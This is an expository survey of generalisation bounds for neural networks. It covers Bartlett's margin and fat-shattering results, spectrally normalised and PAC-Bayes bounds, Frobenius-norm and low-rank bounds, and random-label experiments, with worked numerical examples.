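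The main difficulty was fitting enough information into small weights. A network needs steep ramps to read binary digits, because numbers such as 0.0111 and 0.1000 are close together but start with different digits. Ou and colleagues had avoided this by writing the stored numbers in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 1. A number that starts with 0 is then at most 1/6, and one that starts with 1 is at least 1/3, so a ramp of slope 6 can tell them apart however many digits follow. Nagler's networks divide the input space into cells and store the coefficients of a local polynomial for each cell. Because the function is smooth, the coefficients of neighbouring cells almost determine those of the next cell, so the network saves digits by storing only a one-digit correction instead of each full coefficient.

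The optimal rate can still be very slow when there are many inputs. For s = 2 and a million examples, n^(−2s/(2s+D)) is about 0.00002 with one input, 0.02 with ten inputs and 0.59 with 100 inputs. For comparison, always predicting 0 gives a squared error of at most 1, since g lies between −1 and 1. The theorem assumes that training nearly reaches the lowest possible training error, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

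At fixed depth, larger weights cannot replace width in a ReLU network, but they can with some other activations. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*, use an activation that is a triangular wave for positive inputs and an exponential curve for negative ones. For functions with smoothness s of at most 1, their fixed-depth networks with width N and weights bounded by B reach the optimal regression rate whenever N² log(NB) is of order n^(D/(2s+D)). With s = D = 1, one can either keep B = 1 and let the width grow almost as fast as n^(1/6), or fix the width at five neurons and let the number of digits in the largest weight grow like n^(1/3). In the second case, a thousand times as many examples require ten times as many digits. For b-bit weights, the condition is that N²b is of order n^(D/(2s+D)), and the result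 holds even for networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

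## Bartlett's result: small weights instead of few weights

The covers in the previous section are finite because no weight exceeds B, but their metric entropy still grows in proportion to the number of weights. In the 1990s Peter Bartlett proved a bound in which the number of weights does not appear. It assumes a limit on the sum of the absolute weights entering each unit, and it counts a training example as correct only if the network classifies it with a margin.

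### More weights than examples

In VC theory, the number of training examples a network needs grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, as Bartlett (1993) showed for two-layer threshold networks in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*. In practice, however, networks often did well after training on far fewer examples than they had weights.

Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important...*, attributes the discrepancy to how training uses the data. The VC lower bound applies to learners that judge a network only by the number of training examples it misclassifies. Neural network training usually minimises the squared difference between the output and a label of −1 or +1, which pushes outputs away from zero. If an output has the wrong sign, or is smaller than 0.5 in size, its squared error is at least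 0.25. If the average squared error is 0.01, at most 4 per cent of examples can have such outputs, and the rest have outputs at least 0.5 on the correct side of zero.

For a network with a single output f(x), the margin of an example is yf(x), which is positive when f(x) has the correct sign. Bartlett's bound replaces the training error with R̂_γ(f), the fraction of training examples whose margin is below a chosen value γ.

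### Fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), is a version of the VC dimension at a given scale γ. A class γ-shatters a set of points if each point has a level such that, for every labelling, some function in the class lies at least γ above the level at the points labelled +1 and at least γ below it at the points labelled −1. The size of the largest set that the class γ-shatters is fat(γ). The pseudodimension doesn't require a margin of γ, so it is never smaller than fat(γ). Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, credit the definition to Michael Kearns and Robert Schapire.

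Their textbook gives an example of a class that is infinite by one measure and small by the other. The class contains all functions from [0, 1] to itself whose rises and falls add up to at most 4, and each function outputs +1 where its value is above 1/2. The VC dimension is infinite because a function can cross 1/2 any number of times if each wiggle is small enough. At scale γ = 0.1, however, neighbouring points with opposite labels need values that differ by at least 0.2. Labels that alternate along d points therefore require rises and falls of at least 0.2(d − 1) in total. This total cannot exceed 4, so d is at most 21. At γ = 0.01 the limit is 201.

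If a class contains every multiple of each of its functions, its fat-shattering dimension is the same at every scale γ, because multiplying a function by a large number turns a tiny clearance into a large one. Anthony and Bartlett prove that the dimension then equals the pseudodimension. Linear units with unlimited weights form such a class, so the fat-shattering dimension helps only if the weights are limited.

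### The margin bound

Bartlett proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

R(f) < R̂_γ(f) + √( (2/n) · ( d ln(50en/d) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ) ) ), where d = fat(γ/16).

Covers need a margin to bound error rates, because replacing a network by a nearby representative can flip the sign of an output close to zero. If a representative g stays within γ/2 of f on both the training sample and a ghost sample, then g has a margin of at least γ/2 wherever f has a margin of at least γ, and a margin of at most γ/2 wherever f is wrong. So if f has a much higher error rate on the ghost sample than its margin error rate on the training sample, g also has a large difference between the two samples at margin γ/2. A union bound over the representatives limits the probability that any of them has such a difference.

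The constants in the formula are large, so with a fat-shattering dimension of only 100, an error term of 0.05 and δ = 0.01, it requires about 52 million examples. The result is still important because the fat-shattering dimension can stay finite even as the number of weights grows without limit.

### Approximating a unit by a few of its inputs

To bound the fat-shattering dimension, Bartlett assumes that the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. He also assumes that the units use an activation function with bounded output and slope, such as a sigmoid, and that each input coordinate lies in a bounded range.

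The main step is an averaging argument that Bartlett and others attribute to Bernard Maurey. It applies to a unit that computes a weighted sum of many values between −1 and 1, where the absolute values of the weights sum to A. Suppose we pick one of the values at random, with probability proportional to its absolute weight, and multiply it by A and by the sign of its weight. The result is never larger than A in size, and on average it equals the unit's full sum. The average of k independent picks therefore has an expected squared error of at most A²/k. At least one set of k picks must do as well as the expectation, so some k inputs reproduce the sum with a root-mean-square error of at most A/√k over the sample, however many inputs the unit has.

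Applying this layer by layer gives a cover. An example is a two-layer network with 784 inputs between −1 and 1, A = 2, an activation with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1, and a permitted error of 0.5, split equally between the layers.

1. For the output unit, an error of 0.25 requires (2/0.25)² = 64 picks among the hidden units.
2. The output unit can double any error in the hidden units, so each of the 64 must be accurate to 0.125. This takes (2/0.125)² = 256 picks among the inputs.
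3. In total there are 64 × 256 = 16,384 picks. Each one names an input and a sign, which takes about 10.6 bits.

About 174,000 bits are therefore enough to describe an approximation of the network, however many hidden units it has. All the approximations that can be described this way form a cover, and Bartlett derives the bound on the fat-shattering dimension from the size of this cover.

### Doubling the weights

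If A doubles to 4, the output unit needs four times as many picks, or 256. Each hidden unit must be twice as accurate and its weight sum is twice as large, so it needs 16 times as many picks, or 4,096. The description grows by a factor of 64, to about 11 million bits.

The same factor appears in the theorem. For two layers and D input coordinates, Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, bounds the expected error by an estimate related to the squared training error plus

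A³ √( (log D)/n ),

ignoring constants and factors of log A and log n. Doubling A multiplies this term by 8, so keeping it the same size takes 64 times as many examples. Doubling the number of hidden units costs nothing, and going from a thousand to a million input coordinates only doubles log D.

In a deeper network, each lower layer needs finer accuracy, because all the layers above it can magnify its errors. The general error term is of order

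(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) / γ^L · √( (log D)/n ),

where c is a constant. With five layers, doubling A multiplies the error term by 2¹⁵ and the number of examples by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

If the first-layer weights are unlimited, the bound on the fat-shattering dimension grows in proportion to D instead of log D. For two layers, the bound is of order A²D/γ². The dimension of a linear classifier also grows in proportion to D. Anthony and Bartlett explain the resemblance by noting that a sigmoid is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights is almost linear, and a network of linear units computes a linear function of its inputs however many units it has.

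### Margin bounds without covers

The steep dependence on depth came partly from the proof. Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2000), in *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers*, replaced (cA)^(L(L+1)/2)/γ^L with a term of order (cA)^L/γ. Instead of building a cover for each layer, they measured how well the whole class can match random noise and tracked how much each layer increases this. The approximate effect of doubling A on the number of examples is:

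| Layers | Examples, Bartlett | Examples, Koltchinskii and Panchenko |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 64 | × 16 |
| 3 | × 4,096 | × 64 |
| 5 | × 1.07 billion | × 1,024 |

Halving the margin in a five-layer network also requires 1,024 times as many examples under Bartlett's bound, but only four times as many under the later bound. Koltchinskii and Panchenko show by example that the 1/γ in a general margin bound of this type cannot be replaced with anything that grows more slowly as γ shrinks.

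Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, reduce the argument to a few rules about Rademacher complexity. A weighted average of functions can't match random labels better than the best of those functions, so adding averages to a class doesn't increase its complexity. Taking weighted sums whose absolute weights add up to at most A therefore multiplies the complexity by at most A. Applying an activation that is zero at zero and has slope between -1 and 1 multiplies it by at most 2.

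These rules give a bound for the two-layer example without any cover. The 2D functions that return one input coordinate or its negative have a Rademacher complexity of at most √(2 ln(2D)/n). The hidden units multiply this by 2A and the output unit by A, so

𝓡(H) ≤ 2A² √( 2 ln(2D)/n ).

For a class that contains −f whenever it contains f, Bartlett and Mendelson's margin bound is

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (4/γ) 𝓡(H) + √( ln(2/δ)/(2n) ).

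With D = 784, A = 2, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the last two terms of the margin bound fall to 0.05 at about 24 million examples. The finite-class bound needs 349 million examples for a network with 100 hidden units and 32-bit weights, and 35 billion for one with 10,000 hidden units. But at A = 4 the margin bound needs 387 million, more than the finite-class bound needs for the 100-unit network. The margin bound also uses a larger training error, because it counts correct answers with a margin below 0.5 as mistakes.

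The rule about averages also applies to boosting, which classifies by a weighted vote of many simple classifiers. The bound depends on the complexity of the class these classifiers come from and the margin of the vote, but not on the number of classifiers. Schapire, Freund, Bartlett and Lee proved a bound of this kind in 1998, and Koltchinskii and Panchenko improved it slightly.

### When the weight sums are not small

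Raising the margins by scaling up the output weights does not improve the bound, because A rises in the same proportion. The network has to fit the data with a large margin relative to the size of its weights. Bartlett saw this as support for the common practices of weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and early stopping, which ends training before the weights have grown much.

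In wide networks, limiting A is also a stricter condition than limiting each weight. Engineers often start training from random weights of size about 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs to a unit. With 1,000 inputs, each weight is only about 0.03, but their absolute values sum to about 32. In a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, A⁶ is then about a billion, while the network has about a million weights. The later bound depends on A⁴, which is about a million. If the weights are spread evenly, neither bound clearly improves on counting them. The bounds are better when a few large weights make up most of each unit's sum.

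The theorem also requires A and γ to be fixed before training. Anthony and Bartlett remove this restriction by proving the bound for many values of A and γ at once and dividing δ among them, which loosens the bound by a logarithmic factor. The learner can then use the trained network's weight sum, but the bound is vacuous if that sum is large.

For some two-layer networks, fitting the training data well is enough to keep the output weights small. Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik (2021) show this in *Self-Regularity of Non-Negative Output Weights for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* for networks whose output weights and hidden-unit outputs are all non-negative. The hidden units' contributions then cannot cancel, so a large weight sum would make the predictions too large. In one example, the hidden units are ReLUs with incoming weight vectors of length 1, the inputs have independent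 standard normal coordinates, and the labels have average size 1. If the average squared training error is at most 0.01, the output weights sum to at most about 21 with high probability, for any number of hidden units and any training method. The result requires on the order of D log D examples.

The resulting generalisation guarantee needs on the order of D log² D examples for threshold networks but D⁶ log³ D for ReLU networks. The condition on signs is essential because without it, one can add pairs of identical hidden units with opposite output weights, making the weight sum arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

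### Which measures of weight size work

Weight decay penalises squared weights, not absolute values. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro examined which limits on weight size give bounds that do not depend on the width of a ReLU network in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015). Limiting the sum of the squares of all weights in the network gives such a bound. If the limit applies to each unit separately, it must be on the sum of the absolute weights.

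The argument is to replace a unit with N identical copies and have a unit in the next layer average them, with weight 1/N on each. The network still computes the same function, and the absolute weights into the averaging unit sum to 1 for every N. Their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, is only 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 copies. A limit of 1 on the Euclidean norm of each unit's weights therefore allows these weights to be scaled up a hundredfold. With three or more layers and enough copies, such networks can shatter any number of points with a fixed margin.

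Neyshabur and colleagues also show that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable. One of their constructions has a hidden unit for each possible input, active only for that input, and output weights that store the labels. With 16 coordinates of −1 or +1, there are 65,536 inputs. The absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to 31, including a bias of size 15, and the absolute output weights sum to 65,536. The product of these sums is about two million, slightly less than 2²¹. Since a ReLU network can move scale from one layer to another, 21 layers with a weight sum of 2 per unit are enough to give these inputs any labels with a margin of 1. Each extra layer doubles the available scale, so the number of points that such networks can shatter grows with depth L almost as fast as 2^L.

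Another measure of weight size is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It can be much smaller than the weight sums. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that the fat-shattering dimension still grows with the width when the spectral norm of the hidden layer and the Euclidean norm of the output weights are both bounded, if the activation has a kink at zero, as ReLU does, and the input dimension is large enough. With linear units, the same limits would give a bound that does not depend on width.

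## Bounds from matrix norms and margins in deep networks

The spectral norm can measure how much a layer magnifies its input far more tightly than weight sums do, although limiting spectral norms alone does not remove the dependence on width. In the previous section's example of 1,000 inputs per unit and random weights of size about 1/√1,000, the absolute weights into each unit sum to about 32. The spectral norm of a layer of 1,000 such units is only about 2. Over five such layers, the product of the weight sums is about 34 million, while the product of the spectral norms is 32. In 2017 two groups used the product of spectral norms to prove margin bounds for deep networks.

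### Why the margin needs a scale

Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i in a ReLU network without biases, and suppose that no input vector is longer than r. The first weight matrix turns an input into a vector of length at most s₁r. ReLU only sets negative coordinates to zero, so it cannot lengthen this vector, and the second matrix multiplies its length by at most s₂. After L layers the output has length at most rS, where

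S = s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_L.

The same reasoning applies to the difference between two inputs, so the distance between their outputs is at most S times the distance between the inputs.

A margin of 5 is large if outputs cannot exceed 10, but small if they can reach 10,000. As with Bartlett's weight sums, scaling up the last layer's weights multiplies the margins and S by the same factor, so a bound should depend on the ratio γ/(rS).

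### The spectrally normalised margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network f of a given architecture and every margin γ > 0 satisfy

R(f) ≤ R̂_γ(f) + Õ( (rS/γ) · C · ln N / √n + √( ln(1/δ)/n ) ), where C = ( Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

R̂_γ(f) is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most γ, N is the width, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The sum in the correction C runs over the layers. The distance of layer i from a reference matrix is aᵢ, which is the sum, over all units in the layer, of the Euclidean norm of the difference between a unit's incoming weights and its reference weights.

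The reference matrices can be anything fixed before training. Zero is the simplest choice, and with it aᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 and N. For residual networks, whose layers add a small change to their input, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix. If aᵢ/sᵢ has the same value a/s in every layer, C equals L^1.5 · a/s.

Suppose a network has ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, so S is 1,024. Its bound is 1,024 times larger than that of a network with spectral norms of 1 and the same margins and ratios aᵢ/sᵢ. Because the bound shrinks like 1/√n, offsetting this factor takes 1,024², or about a million, times as many examples. With spectral norms of 1.1, the factor is only 2.6, and offsetting it takes 6.7 times as many examples.

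Doubling every weight of a trained ten-layer ReLU network without biases would not change the bound, because the product of its layers' norms and its margins would both grow 1,024-fold. The bound becomes worse when the layers can magnify some vectors much more than they magnify the training examples. For instance, each layer may double one direction in its input while the examples lie mostly in others.

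### How the covering proof works

The proof builds a finite list of networks that need to approximate the class only on the training inputs. Let β be the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the n training inputs, so β is at most r√n.

1. Cover one layer. Maurey's averaging argument from the previous section now applies to a whole weight matrix at once. Each random pick names an input coordinate, a unit and a sign, so there are at most 2N² options. With a zero reference, a²β²/ε² picks reproduce the layer's outputs on all training examples with a total error of ε. The logarithm of the number of approximations is therefore about (a²β²/ε²) ln(2N²).
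2. Pass the error through the network. Later layers can multiply an error in layer i by their spectral norms. With ten layers of norm 2, an error of 0.001 after the first layer can become 0.512 at the output. Earlier layers can magnify the data entering layer i in the same way. Together, these effects contribute every spectral norm except sᵢ, so the cost of layer i is (βS · aᵢ/sᵢ)² / ηᵢ², times the logarithm, where ηᵢ is the error it may cause at the output.
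3. Divide the permitted error. The shares ηᵢ must add up to ε. The cheapest division gives each layer a share proportional to (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3), and the total cost is then (β²S²/ε²) · C² · ln(2N²). The unusual exponents in C come from this step.
4. Convert the cover into a bound. Dudley's inequality turns it into a limit on the Rademacher complexity. A loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to γ then gives a bound on the error rate.

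As in Bartlett's earlier bound, a union bound over a grid of norms and margins lets the learner use the trained network's norms.

### Margins on real and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories), using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. They then repeated the training with random labels. On CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. After they divided each margin by rSC/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, the network trained on true labels had clearly larger margins.

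The normalised margins also ranked other tasks by difficulty. They were far larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. When both datasets had random labels, the margins were slightly smaller on MNIST. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, looked about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on it was indeed large.

During training, S kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. Dividing S by the margin removed this growth, and the distribution of normalised margins converged. Weight decay did not visibly change the margins. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) instead recommends training for large margins directly or smoothing the labels.

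These experiments support the bound's ranking, although its numerical value is far too large to be informative, as the next section explains. They are weaker evidence for the correction C, because the plots used the sum of absolute weights in place of aᵢ, and two other norms gave nearly the same results. Bartlett and colleagues leave open why gradient descent finds networks with large normalised margins.

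### A proof that perturbs the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound without a cover. Their starting point is the PAC-Bayes theorem of David McAllester, which applies to randomised predictors. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a probability distribution P over weights, called the prior. After training, it chooses another distribution Q and draws its network from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

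average expected error ≤ average training error + 2 √( 2( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ) ) / (n − 1) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. If both are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, KL is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².

The proof centres the prior P at zero and the posterior Q at the trained weights, so sampling from Q adds random noise to the trained network. More noise makes the KL divergence between Q and P smaller, so the proof adds as much as the margins allow.

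1. If the noise in layer i has spectral norm uᵢ, and uᵢ is at most sᵢ/L, the output changes by at most e · rS · Σ uᵢ/sᵢ, where e is about 2.718. The argument goes layer by layer, as in the rounding calculation for bounded weights.
2. Gaussian noise of size σ has a spectral norm of order σ√(N ln(LN)) in each layer. The proof chooses σ so that, with probability at least 1/2, no output score moves by γ/4 or more.
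3. Noise of this size changes the difference between two scores by less than γ/2. A network that is wrong without noise therefore has a margin below γ/2 with noise, which lets the proof transfer the guarantee to the trained network itself.

The noise level cannot depend on the trained weights, because the prior uses it too. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore rescale the layers to have equal spectral norms, which does not change a ReLU network's output, and apply a union bound over a grid of possible values.

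Let Fᵢ be the Frobenius norm of layer i, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The resulting gap is of order

(rS/γ) · √( L² N ln(LN) · Σ Fᵢ²/sᵢ² / n ).

For ten layers of width 1,000, each with spectral norm 2, and r = γ = 1, the proof permits noise of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per weight. A typical weight in a random matrix with this spectral norm is about 0.03, which is about 700,000 times the permitted noise. If the spectral norms were 1, the permitted noise would be 512 times larger.

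Bartlett and colleagues' bound is never worse, up to logarithmic factors, because aᵢ is at most √N · Fᵢ when the reference is zero. The two agree when all units in a layer have equally large incoming weights. An earlier version of the Bartlett bound used absolute weights and could be worse for dense matrices.

### Frobenius norms and independence of size

The width-free 2015 bound of Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro multiplies the product of the Frobenius norms by 2^L, because its proof pays the usual factor of 2 for each activation. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, replace 2^L with about √L. They bound the average of an exponential of the quantity they want and take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, where 2^L contributes only L ln 2. The result is

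𝓡(H) ≤ r ( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) · F₁F₂⋯F_L / √n.

For ten layers, the bracket is 4.7, compared with 1,024 before. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) recovers this bound and extends it to activations such as the sigmoid, with an explicit depth factor of at most about L.

Golowich and colleagues also remove the depth factor entirely. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most ten times the product of the spectral norms, then at least one of the first 100 layers has a ratio Fᵢ/sᵢ of at most 10^(1/100), or about 1.023, because the ratio is never below 1. That layer's matrix is close to rank one, so replacing it with a rank-one matrix changes the output only slightly. A rank-one matrix passes on a single number, so the later layers compute a function of one number. Functions of one number that cannot change quickly form a small class, however many layers compute them.

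Under the depth-independent bound, the gap shrinks only like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four. Ignoring constants, with 60,000 examples and a ratio of ten between the products, this bound is better only for networks with more than about 20,000 layers. It also requires the product of the Frobenius norms to stay bounded, but that product is again 2^L if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2.

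*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound that uses the Frobenius norm only for the first layer and spectral norms for the others. For a related class, however, it proves that the number of examples must grow like 2^(B²/ε²), where B is the norm limit, apart from logarithms in the exponent. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, this expression equals 2¹⁰⁰.

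### The all-layer margin

The product S describes the worst case, in which every layer magnifies the same vector as much as it can. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, avoid this worst case by redefining the margin. They add a perturbation to each layer's output, scaled by the length of that layer's input. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest total size of these perturbations that makes the network misclassify it, where the total is the square root of the sum of squared sizes.

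For a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, m is the ordinary margin. For a chain of ten one-neuron layers that each double a positive input, the output is 1,024 times the input, but m is only 2. To change the sign of the output, the perturbation of at least one layer must cancel that layer's signal, which takes a perturbation of 2 however many layers the chain has.

Changing the weights of one layer has the same effect as some perturbation of its output. If the layers of two networks differ by at most ε₁, …, ε_L, their all-layer margins therefore differ by at most √(Σ εᵢ²), with no product of norms. So the complexities of the layers add instead of multiplying. For a network with no training errors, Wei and Ma bound the expected error by order

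( Σ cᵢ ) · √( average of 1/m² over the training examples ) · (ln n)² / √n,

where cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i and is at most about √N · Fᵢ.

The all-layer margin is hard to compute exactly. For smooth activations, Wei and Ma bound it from below using the output margin, the lengths of the hidden vectors and the network's sensitivity to small changes at each example. The main term of this estimate divides the sensitivity by the output margin. The generalisation bound therefore becomes exponential again if the network magnifies small changes exponentially at its training examples and its output margins do not grow in proportion.

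Wei and Ma also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins. Before each weight update, their method finds perturbations of the hidden layers that increase the loss, then trains the network to withstand them. For WideResNet-28-10, a large image classifier, the best validation error fell from 3.82 to 3.00 per cent on CIFAR-10 and, without data augmentation, from 30.04 to 24.67 per cent on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single run. The improvement suggests that the all-layer margin is a useful training target, but these experiments do not test the numerical value of the bound.

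### Comparing the bounds with counting parameters

The table compares networks whose L layers all have the same norms s, F and a, assuming r = γ and ignoring constants and logarithms. The examples have ten layers of width 1,000 and spectral norm 1. Orthogonal layers preserve the length of every vector, so F = √N and a = N. The rank-one layers have F = 1 and spread their weight evenly over all units, so a = √N.

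| Bound | Gap × √n | Orthogonal layers | Rank-one layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro | 2^L F^L | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Golowich and colleagues | √L F^L | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | L^1.5 s^(L−1) a | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | L^1.5 s^(L−1) F√N | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| Wei and Ma | L F√N / m | 10,000 / m | 320 / m |
| VC dimension | LN | 10,000 | 10,000 |
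| Lower bound, Frobenius norms limited | F^L | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Lower bound, spectral norms limited | s^L √N | 32 | 32 |

Golowich and colleagues prove both lower bounds, which apply to the whole class of networks with the given norm limits. The spectral-norm result shows that any bound that assumes only limits on those norms must include a factor of √N. But for more than one layer, their construction uses an activation that does not act on each unit separately, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

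Counting parameters is better for the orthogonal layers, even though their spectral norms are ideal. In general, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues is smaller than the VC bound when

(rS/γ) · (a/s) < N/√L.

For ten layers of width 1,000, the right-hand side is 316. Random weights give a/s of about 500, so the parameter-counting bound is tighter even if the margin is as large as rS. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that norm bounds can improve on the VC bound only if the weight matrices have some structure, such as many similar units or low rank.

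If every spectral norm is 2 and γ = r, the first factor alone is 1,024. Even in the best case of a/s = 1, the norm bound is then tighter only above a width of about 3,200. For layers with evenly spread weights, a/s is at least √N, so the width would have to exceed ten million.

Bounds that count parameters depend only logarithmically on the weight magnitude B, by the earlier covering argument for bounded weights. For ten layers of width 100 and an accuracy of 0.01, doubling B from 1 to 2 lengthens the description of each weight from about 78 to 88 bits, so the number of examples needed rises by about 13 per cent rather than a million-fold.

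### Low-rank layers and Transformers

Recent bounds combine parameter counting with norm bounds by counting parameters only for the directions a matrix stretches most. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, split each weight matrix at a singular-value threshold. The directions above the threshold form a low-rank matrix, whose parameters they count. The rest has a small Frobenius norm, so they use a norm bound for it, which adds little to the total.

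An index p between 0 and 2 sets the balance, and the learner can choose it for each layer after training. At p = 0 the bound depends on the number of parameters, and for layers of rank k the sample complexity is of order NkL² instead of N²L². With N = 1,000, L = 10 and k = 10, this reduces the order from 100 million to 1 million. For larger p, the number of examples needed grows like S^(2p/(p+2)). In the example with S = 1,024, this factor is 1 at p = 0, about 100 at p = 1 and 1,024 at p = 2. An earlier low-rank bound multiplied the gap by a constant to the power L. The constant is at least 11, so the factor for ten layers is at least about 26 billion.

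Training may favour low-rank matrices by itself. Ledent and colleagues note that, in a network of L linear layers, penalising the squared weights is equivalent to penalising the sum of the overall matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. With ten layers, a singular value of 0.01 adds about 0.4 to the penalty and a singular value of 1 adds 1, so the penalty comes close to the number of non-zero singular values, which is the rank. Similar results hold for networks with activations only under specific conditions.

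Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, apply the method to simplified Transformers with one attention head per layer. Earlier bounds contained a factor c^L, where c limits how much one layer can magnify an error. Their bound replaces it with c^(Lp/(p+2)). For c = 2, ten layers and p = 1, this reduces the factor from 1,024 to about 10. On a family of small pretrained language models, they compared the leading factor of their bound with that of an earlier norm bound, but did not compare the complete bounds on the error. Their factor grew much more slowly with depth and width.

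Sakai and Imaizumi's bound grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) avoids this dependence by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each matrix, and also gives a version based on rank.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, count directions in the data entering each layer instead of directions in the weights. Let kᵢ be the effective rank of the vectors entering layer i, roughly the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. For a network of constant width N, the gap is at most of order √( (N/n) Σ kᵢ ) when a few directions dominate.

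The proof also shows where the norm product comes from. Each direction contributes a term of about ln(1 + x), where x grows with the square of how much the layers magnify that direction. Replacing ln(1 + x) with the larger number x gives a bound with a product of spectral norms. For x = 1,024², the logarithm is about 14, while x is about a million.

The unconditional theorem uses the vectors of unseen inputs as well as those of the training examples, so the learner cannot compute its bound. Li and Xu prove a computable version that holds if the important directions in the training data also capture nearly all the variation in new data. Whether simpler properties of the trained network guarantee this condition is an open problem.

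## What the bounds give when computed on trained networks

Researchers have computed the bounds in the previous sections for trained networks, mostly image classifiers, and compared them with the measured test errors. Parameter-count and norm bounds are nearly always vacuous for these networks, and many norm bounds also move in the opposite direction to the test error when the training set, the depth or the training settings change.

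### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then trained the same architectures on a copy of the data in which every image had a random label. They kept all other settings the same, including the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image.

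| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels.

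When trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with random labels, the Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 90 percentage points. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the number of examples must allow for this gap, so it cannot be below about 90 points. The same bound applies to true labels, where the gap is only 14 points, so it is vacuous there too. Counting parameters gives far larger values. For 1.65 million weights, the finite-class bound is 1,900 points at 32 bits per weight and 340 points at one bit per weight.

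*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the possibility that training reaches only a small, simple part of the class, to which a much better bound would apply. If that part were simple, its members could not fit random labels, and the training error would have been high.

Explicit regularisation does not resolve the problem either. Inception still fitted the random labels when trained with weight decay, although AlexNet did not. With true labels, removing both weight decay and random image cropping lowered Inception's test accuracy only from 89.1 to 85.8 per cent.

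This argument need not apply to norm and margin bounds, because they depend on the trained weights. Bartlett and colleagues found that networks trained on true labels have larger normalised margins than networks trained on random labels.

### Norm bounds on standard networks

The path norm is one of the strongest norm measures for ReLU networks. It is the sum of the absolute products of the weights along each path from an input to an output. For the network w₃ ReLU(w₁x) + w₄ ReLU(w₂x), the path norm is |w₁w₃| + |w₂w₄|. It does not change when a unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, and it is never larger than the product of the layers' largest weight sums.

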